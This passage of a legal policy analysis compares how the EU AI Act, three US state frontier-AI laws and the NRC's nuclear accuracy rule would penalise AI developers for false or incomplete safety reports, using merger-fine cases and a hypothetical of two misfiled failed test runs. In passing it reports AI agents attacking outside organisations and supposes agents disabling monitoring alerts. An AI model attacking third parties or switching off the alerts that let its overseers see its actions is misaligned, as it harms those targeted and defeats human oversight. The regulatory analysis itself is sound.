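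It is unclear whether Article 101(1)(b) applies if the developer in the example leaves the alarming result out of its model report. The provision covers a provider that does not comply with an Article 91 request or that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The second part could apply even without such a request, or it could apply only to replies to one.

The main argument for the broader reading is that Article 99(5) expressly applies to information supplied "in reply to a request", while Article 101(1)(b) omits that phrase. Legislators used the phrase again in Article 75c in July 2026 but did not add it to Article 101. The broader reading also fits how the AI Office works. Officials rely on reports and discussions before they send a formal request, and a provider could do the most harm by misleading them at that stage.

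The narrower reading has support too. The sentence begins with Article 91 requests, so a reader could naturally take the rest to cover only answers to those requests. Article 91 also requires the Commission to warn a provider about the fines when it requests information, but a provider that volunteers information receives no such warning. Where legislators wanted to penalise false voluntary answers about AI systems, they wrote this into Article 75a and required a warning. Courts also usually interpret unclear penalty provisions narrowly.

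The Commission does not appear to have published guidance that settles the question. The summary on its Article 101 page lists providers that "do not properly provide requested information or documents", which favours the narrower reading, but the page also states that its summaries are not legally binding.

The narrower reading is probably safer for information that a provider truly volunteers, such as a remark in an informal meeting. Providers would have good reason to stop talking to the AI Office if any careless remark could lead to a fine. The case for the narrower reading is weaker for a model report, because a provider prepares it carefully and uses it to show that it complies with the law.

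Whether a model report counts as a reply to a request may matter little, since the Commission has two other ways to penalise a false one. It could argue that the provider has breached its duty to assess and reduce risks or its duty to report serious incidents, either of which carries the same maximum fine under Article 101(1)(a). It could also send an Article 91 request for the report and all the test results behind it, and the information the provider then supplied would clearly be a reply to a request.

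According to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*, officials said on 31 July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately briefed the Commission about their models' attacks on other organisations before disclosing the attacks publicly. Article 101 took effect two days later, so even under the broader reading, the Commission would struggle to fine either company for an error in those earlier briefings.

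Neither Article 99(5) nor Article 101(1)(b) covers statements to the public. A chief executive who gives a newspaper a false account of a safety test has not supplied information to the Commission. But if the company answers a Commission request by sending that interview, the false account becomes part of its answer. The Act separately requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and a false summary could breach that duty. EU consumer law can still apply to misleading advertising.

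### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety, and more than 30 companies about copyright.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission could check many of the answers against contracts and logs. Proving that a developer had answered falsely about whether its model might cause a disaster would be much harder.

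The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may be confusing. Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and the AI Act now uses the same term for voluntary answers about AI systems. Article 91 does not give model providers that choice. Euractiv reported that companies had to reply, but that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not replying. The title therefore probably means that the request is a first step, rather than that a reply is optional.

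The Commission initially named no recipients. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the German news agency dpa that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests (*KI-Angriffe*, an article on the Swiss site persoenlich.com). By 9 November every company sent the safety questions had replied, and officials were studying the answers (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

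On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

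She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This makes it harder to judge a false answer. If a company reports three incidents and later finds ten more, its first answer was incomplete. Whether it was negligent depends on whether competent monitoring would have found the others in time. The company would have little excuse if it had ignored alerts about them, but a better one if the agents had disabled the alerts in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

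A company might also argue that the Commission had no right to request the information. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. If OpenAI had already put GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, on the EU market, the exemption would help it less with that model than with the other, which was unreleased.

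Neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have announced a fine for false information under the Act by late November 2026. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission always starts with requests for information but could also open investigations. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged EU leaders to support stronger measures, including fines where necessary. The signatories also wanted officials to be able to verify companies' claims about their test results and computing power.

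### What counted as negligence in merger cases

The European Commission has punished false information for years under its merger rules. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and wait for approval. Under the 2004 Merger Regulation, the Commission can fine them up to 1 per cent of turnover if they intentionally or negligently give it incorrect or misleading information.

Three of its decisions suggest how it might apply the AI Act:

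| Company and fine | What the company misstated | Effect on the merger decision |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, €110 million in 2017 | In 2014, while buying WhatsApp, it claimed that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The technical means already existed. | None. The Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match them. |
| General Electric, €52 million in 2019 | In January 2017, while buying the wind-turbine blade maker LM Wind, it claimed that it was not developing a more powerful offshore turbine than its existing one. It was already offering customers a 12-megawatt model. | None on its own deal, because it submitted correct information before the Commission approved it. |
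| Sigma-Aldrich, €7.5 million in 2021 | In 2015, during its takeover by Merck, it gave misleading information about a packaging project called iCap, which was closely linked to a business it had agreed to sell. | The takeover approval stood, but the required sale left out iCap. |

The Commission concluded that Facebook had been at least negligent because its staff had known the accounts could be matched and the company had known the subject mattered to the merger review. It did not need to show that the person who wrote the answer knew it was false.

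The reasoning in the General Electric case was similar. The Commission had asked a specific question about products in development, and the company should have recognised that the new turbine was relevant. Sigma-Aldrich also received specific questions about research linked to the business it was selling, and knew about its own project.

If the Commission applies the same reasoning to the AI Act, a developer will have to ask its engineers before it answers. Suppose its lawyers report nine virus tests because nobody told them about the tenth. The developer would probably be negligent even though its lawyers believed their answer, because its engineers knew about the tenth test and the Commission's question showed that the results mattered. A similar case in California would be harder to predict because SB 53 leaves open whose knowledge counts as the company's.

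Facebook and General Electric also paid fines even though their errors did not change the decisions on their mergers. The Commission was concerned because it needed accurate information to investigate properly. An AI developer is therefore unlikely to avoid a fine merely by showing that its model was safe, though that could affect how serious the Commission considers the error.

General Electric's case also shows that correcting an error does not guarantee immunity. The company withdrew its notification and submitted a corrected one about a month after the first, but only after the Commission had learned about the turbine from a third party. A company that corrected an error before anyone noticed would have a stronger case for leniency, though the AI Act does not promise any.

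The Commission discovered these first two errors through information available to it rather than by inspecting the companies' offices. It had a tip about General Electric's turbine, and WhatsApp had announced in 2016 that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. AI companies' customers, and organisations attacked by the companies' AI agents, could similarly provide information that exposes errors. They are less likely to know about a failed test that the company kept to itself.

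The fines were well below the maximum, at about 0.4 per cent of annual turnover for Facebook and about 0.05 per cent for General Electric. Facebook's fine would have been higher if it had not cooperated and admitted the breach. For an AI company with €20 billion in turnover, the same percentages would mean fines of about €80 million and €10 million, compared with a maximum of €600 million under Article 101.

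The Commission might not use those percentages for AI, where the maximum is three times as high and a false answer could conceal a danger to life. But it has more leverage under merger law, because a company normally cannot complete a notified merger until the Commission approves it, and so has a strong reason to answer questions promptly. An AI developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and could be selling it to millions of people before officials discover that an answer was false.

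## The nuclear and AI rules compared on the same facts

The bans in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical, so they share a column below. They differ mainly in their start dates and in the penalty for a repeat violation.

| Question | NRC, 10 CFR 50.9 | California, New York and Illinois | EU, Article 99(5) | EU, Article 101(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Licensees and applicants | Frontier developers, but only large ones face penalties | Companies and individuals who answer a request | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
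| Who must receive the statement? | The NRC, or nobody if it is in a required record | Anyone | A national authority or notified body | The Commission |
| What must it be about? | Anything the company tells the NRC or must keep on file | Catastrophic risk, its management, or a large developer's framework | Whatever the request covers | Whatever the request covers, and possibly more |
| Do omissions count? | Yes | Only if they make the rest misleading | Yes | Yes |
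| Must the error be material? | Yes: capable of influencing the NRC | Yes, but the laws do not define it | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| What state of mind does a breach require? | None | None, apart from the exception below | None stated, though courts may require negligence | Intent or negligence |
| Is there a good-faith defence? | No | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | None stated | None stated, but a careful mistake is not negligent |
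| Must the speaker correct an error? | In effect, yes | No | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Who enforces it, and what is the maximum? | The NRC; $372,240 per violation per day, or loss of the licence | The state's Attorney General; $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | National authorities or courts; €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher | The Commission; €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher |

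Section 50.9, the nuclear rule, requires operators to give the NRC complete and accurate information, but it does not cover what they tell a newspaper. The state bans cover statements to both officials and newspapers, but only if the statements are false or misleading. The EU provisions are closer to the nuclear rule, except that they apply mainly when an official has asked a question.

### Two failed runs

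Suppose it is March 2028, when all of these laws will apply unless legislators change them. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion tests whether its new model can break into a simulated company network. The developer has promised 20 runs in its framework, and the model passes only if it never gets in. It gets in twice, but an engineer saves those two runs in the wrong folder. The employee who writes up the results sees 18 clean runs and doesn't ask why there aren't 20. The developer announces that the model passed every test in its framework. A month later, another engineer finds the two missing runs.

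Nobody lied, but anyone who had counted the runs would have caught the mistake.

In the nuclear version, the same company runs a reactor and tests a safety pump that must start 20 times out of 20. The company has a clean record. The NRC would have opened a substantial further inquiry if it had known that two starts failed, so the error is a level III violation. The employee was careless but never suspected that anything was wrong, so the error does not meet the NRC's standard for "careless disregard", which it treats as wilful.

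The table gives the legal maximum in each case. The state figures assume that all three states sue and that each counts the claim as one first violation.

| What the company does | Reactor operator, NRC | AI developer, three states | AI developer, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the claim in a blog post | No breach | $3 million | No breach of either provision |
| Makes it in a filing | $372,240 | $3 million, possibly more | $600 million, if Article 101(1)(b) covers reports nobody requested |
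| Makes it in reply to a formal request | $372,240 | $3 million | $600 million if the Commission asked, $200 million if a national authority did |
| Stays silent after finding the error | Up to $372,240 a day | No further breach | No express further breach |

The blog post breaches only the state bans. The developer acted in good faith, but it would struggle to show that announcing the results without counting them was reasonable, so the exception probably would not apply. California could also use its older consumer law, as it did in *People v. OpenAI*, and would then avoid that exception. A reactor operator can breach section 50.9 through a blog post only if it also gives the post to the NRC. But if the required test log also omitted the two failed starts, the log alone would be a breach.

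In the states, the filing would be the regular summary of risks from internal use. A large developer has a separate duty to send a compliant summary, and that duty has no good-faith exception. If courts treated the defective summary as a second violation, the maximum penalty could reach $10 million, with $2 million in California and $4 million in each of the other two states. That would be harsh for misplacing one folder, but a court has to consider severity. In Europe, the filing would be the developer's report on its new model. If Article 101(1)(b) does not cover that report, the Commission could still argue that the developer broke its duty to assess risks, which carries the same maximum fine.

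A formal request removes that doubt in Europe. The developer's engineers had the two runs and could tell from the question that the results mattered. Facebook was negligent in its merger case for roughly the same reasons. A national authority would more likely ask about a product than about the model itself, and could impose the lower fine. The request changes less in the United States, because the state bans already cover statements to anyone. The NRC might take the error more seriously, as it did with the Vogtle test count, where managers knew the agency cared about the answer.

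The company is liable in all of these cases, and the employee who miscounted generally is not. The NRC can bar individuals from the industry temporarily or permanently (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*, 2026), but its misconduct rule for individuals covers deliberate acts, and the miscount was an accident.

### The day someone opens the folder

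The rules differ most in what they encourage the company to do next.

The reactor operator has good reason to admit the error. The NRC's Enforcement Policy measures how promptly a company corrected a problem from the day it became aware of it, so the month in which nobody knew does not count against the operator. If the operator then corrects the report quickly and checks its other reports for the same mistake, it normally pays no penalty. If it knows about the error and leaves it uncorrected, the NRC can add a penalty for each day, depending on factors such as how far managers were to blame and whether anyone was hurt. Sixty days at the maximum daily penalty would come to about $22 million. The operator may also have to report the failed starts within two working days if it recognises that they are significant, so its silence could be a breach even if it made its only claim in a blog post.

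Under the state laws, an AI developer that corrects a false or misleading statement has no guarantee of a lower penalty. A court might be more lenient with a company that admitted the violation, but the correction would also alert the Attorney General to a violation that might otherwise stay hidden. A cautious lawyer could advise the company to stop making the claim, since repeating it would be a new violation, but not to correct it.

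Neither EU provision expressly requires a correction, but the Commission must consider how long a breach lasted when it sets a fine, so 60 days of silence could increase an already large fine.

New York imposes a small daily penalty on large developers that leave false information uncorrected in the statement identifying their owners and contacts, and the Illinois General Assembly copied the penalty. In both states, these developers therefore have a clearer duty to correct errors in that statement, such as a wrong address, than to correct wrong test results.

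### A licence the company can lose

The NRC's maximum daily fine is about 0.002 per cent of the company's revenue in this example. Fines that small cannot be the main reason a reactor operator takes section 50.9 seriously. The operator has more to fear from losing permission to run the plant, even temporarily. The long shutdown at Davis-Besse cost far more than all the fines.

The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence immediately, without a prior hearing, if public safety requires it or if the violation was wilful. For an ordinary fine, under eCFR's *Civil penalties*, the agency first serves a notice with a proposed amount, and the company normally has 20 days to pay or explain why it should not. If the NRC then imposes the fine, the company can ask for a hearing. By contrast, an attorney general has to sue and persuade a judge before an AI developer owes anything.

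New York and Illinois require something closer to registration than to a licence. The New York State Senate's text bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and Illinois has the same rule. The statement gives the state the names of owners and contacts, but neither law lets officials refuse or cancel it because the developer misled someone about safety. A developer that ignored the requirement for a year would face a penalty of $365,000, plus any unpaid fees.

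The EU has more leverage because, under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. The provider doesn't need a licence, so it can release the model first and wait for the Commission to object. But the Commission still decides whether to act against the model, and a false answer could affect that decision.

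The NRC judges whether information is material by its bearing on agency decisions. The agency dropped the Vogtle charge about moisture because it had not needed the missing history to decide on the restart. No official in California decides whether a developer may release a model, so the two failed runs could not have changed an approval. A court would instead have to ask whether the runs mattered to the public, to customers or to an official reading the summary, and these readers may care about different things.

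### A promise specific enough to break

The developer in the example got into trouble partly because its framework was precise. The developer had promised 20 runs with no break-ins, and the results showed two. If it had promised only "rigorous testing before release", it could have maintained that the model passed because two break-ins in 20 were acceptable, and a state would have found it hard to prove otherwise.

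A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. It can't remove the risk entirely, because the bans also cover misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If readers took "passed" to mean that the model never got in, the claim could mislead them whatever the framework promised. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" should also help, but the developer still chooses the number of runs and the pass mark.

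A reactor operator has much less room for this. The NRC writes many of the standards itself, and a plant's licence includes technical specifications that limit things like coolant leakage. The NRC (2026) presumes that the public is adequately protected if a plant complies with its regulations. When an operator reports that it meets a limit, the agency usually knows the limit and how to measure compliance with it.

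Still, a company can breach an accuracy duty without misstating a number. At North Anna, the company did so by not properly disclosing a geological fault. At Davis-Besse, FENOC broke the rule with the phrase "some accumulation" of boric acid. Detailed standards make it easier to prove that a claim is false, but a regulator can enforce an accuracy duty without them if it asks specific questions and has staff who understand the answers.

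With AI, even a specific answer can be hard to judge. A pump that doesn't start has clearly failed, but a model may break into a network in two of 20 runs and in none of the next 20. A developer that reports only the second set has left out something important, but even if it reports both, experts may disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

### How the missing runs might come to light

Inspections and investigations uncover most violations of nuclear rules, according to the NRC. But that covers violations of every kind, and the best-known cases of inaccurate statements came to light in other ways. Physical damage exposed the false answers at Davis-Besse, although inspectors had been on site throughout, and an allegation led to the Vogtle investigation. Inspectors seem most useful once someone has a reason to look. They can then compare the company's claims with the plant's logs.

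The three states have no inspectors to do this, and the records may not survive. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only the full text of documents that a developer has redacted. The two runs were never in those documents, so the company could delete the records of them in a routine clear-out without breaching the rule. A nuclear plant must keep many of its safety test records whether or not it publishes them.

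The Illinois law goes a little further by requiring large developers to publish risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". If a summary gave the number of runs, a simple program could compare it with the framework and flag the difference between 18 and 20. But developers write the summaries, and the law does not expressly require them to include the number.

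An employee is probably more likely to notice. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who work on critical safety incidents report problems internally and anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its response, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

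This process could affect liability as well as detection. Once a report about the two runs has reached the board, the company can hardly repeat the original claim in good faith. If the company punishes the employee, and the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. These protections help only if the employee wants to speak up, and an engineer who has just found an embarrassing folder might prefer not to report it.

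Audits could also expose the error, since an auditor who compares the framework with the test results will ask about the missing runs. When a company's own outside auditor finds a problem, the NRC normally gives the company credit for finding it itself. Illinois will require audits but doesn't offer that credit, so a developer there may be less eager to give its auditor full access to its records.

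After an AI model is released, outsiders can often run a similar test themselves, which they can't do with a reactor. If the model really breaks in 10 per cent of the time, an outside tester who tries 20 times has about an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one break-in. Outsiders can't test a model that the company doesn't release, and the public version may refuse requests that the test version accepted.

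When an AI system causes damage outside the company, the victim may hold some of the evidence. Hugging Face knew about the July 2026 attack before OpenAI did, according to California's complaint. At Davis-Besse the damage was inside the reactor, where only people on site could find it. Waiting for an accident is still a poor way to check a safety claim, because people rely on the claim in the meantime.

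### Other industries as models for AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI was an early supporter of regulating AI like a hazardous industry. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. Later that month he and two colleagues wrote that the most advanced AI efforts would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites around the world. California's law includes almost nothing Altman asked for, although most of it already exists in the NRC's system for nuclear operators.

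The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against licensing in 2023. They thought it would be hard to enforce as training became cheaper, and would concentrate AI in a few companies. Their objection about enforcement is serious for any law meant to control everyone who can build a powerful model. It is weaker against a duty that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, since they are easy to find.

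Another worry is that regulators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues recommended that regulators start with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and make the rules more specific over time. California has adopted the broad principles but has not provided for much of the close supervision that would let officials notice when a developer interprets its own principles too generously.

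The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's approach to AI with securities law, because the state requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public and others to judge which models are good or bad. Securities law is a closer match for the state bans than the nuclear rule is, since the bans protect anyone who hears the statement. But investors can also rely on independently audited accounts, and readers of a safety framework in California or New York have no equivalent.

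Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares SB 315's audit requirement with those in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and South Carolina's age-appropriate design code. The firm thinks regulators are moving from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work.

Commentators disagree about how much checking California already does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, based its principles on "trust but verify". Singer and colleagues write in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 follows that approach, because companies design their own risk management and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Akerman sees no clear mechanism in California or New York for verifying that a developer follows its framework.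 The text of SB 53 supports Akerman, because it gives officials no power to inspect a developer or order a test.

### Whether section 50.9 would work for AI

These writers discuss licences, audits and disclosure. The arguments below about section 50.9 are inferences from the rules and enforcement cases, not from a published comparison with the AI laws.

The first reason to copy the rule is that the regulator would be more likely to learn about the two failed runs. Under a false-statement ban, the developer could have avoided a breach by publishing a carefully worded sentence about the 18 clean runs, or by publishing less. An accuracy duty would require it to tell the regulator about all 20 runs if they mattered to the subject. The regulator also would not have to prove that anyone had lied, which took years to prove in the cases against individuals at Davis-Besse. If the regulator copied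 the NRC's approach to corrections as well, the engineer who opened the folder would have a much better chance of persuading the company to report its contents.

The argument against a similar duty for AI developers is that the NRC had licensing decisions to make, inspectors to check operators' answers, and standards to compare them with. Without these, a duty to be "complete" could be unmanageable. A large developer may run thousands of tests on one model, most of them of no interest to anyone outside the company. A nervous developer might send everything, as commenters feared nuclear operators would in 1987, and bury the two bad runs among the rest. The regulator would also have little chance of noticing if a dishonest developer sent only favorable results. The duty might then fall hardest on companies that keep good records and admit their mistakes.

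This objection is strong against a duty that covers everything a developer writes down, but much weaker against one that covers answers to specific official questions, because the question defines what counts as a complete answer. For example, a developer can fully answer "What happened in each of the 20 runs?" on one page, and officials can ask it without licensing the developer or stationing an inspector there. The Commission can already ask model providers such questions and fine them for careless answers.

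A state could do something similar for a few important documents without adopting the rest of the nuclear system. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would make it a violation to "omit a material fact" from a certification about a developer's agreement with a federal agency. That covers only one document, but legislators could apply the same wording to a summary of test results. They would still need to give someone the power to request the full results.
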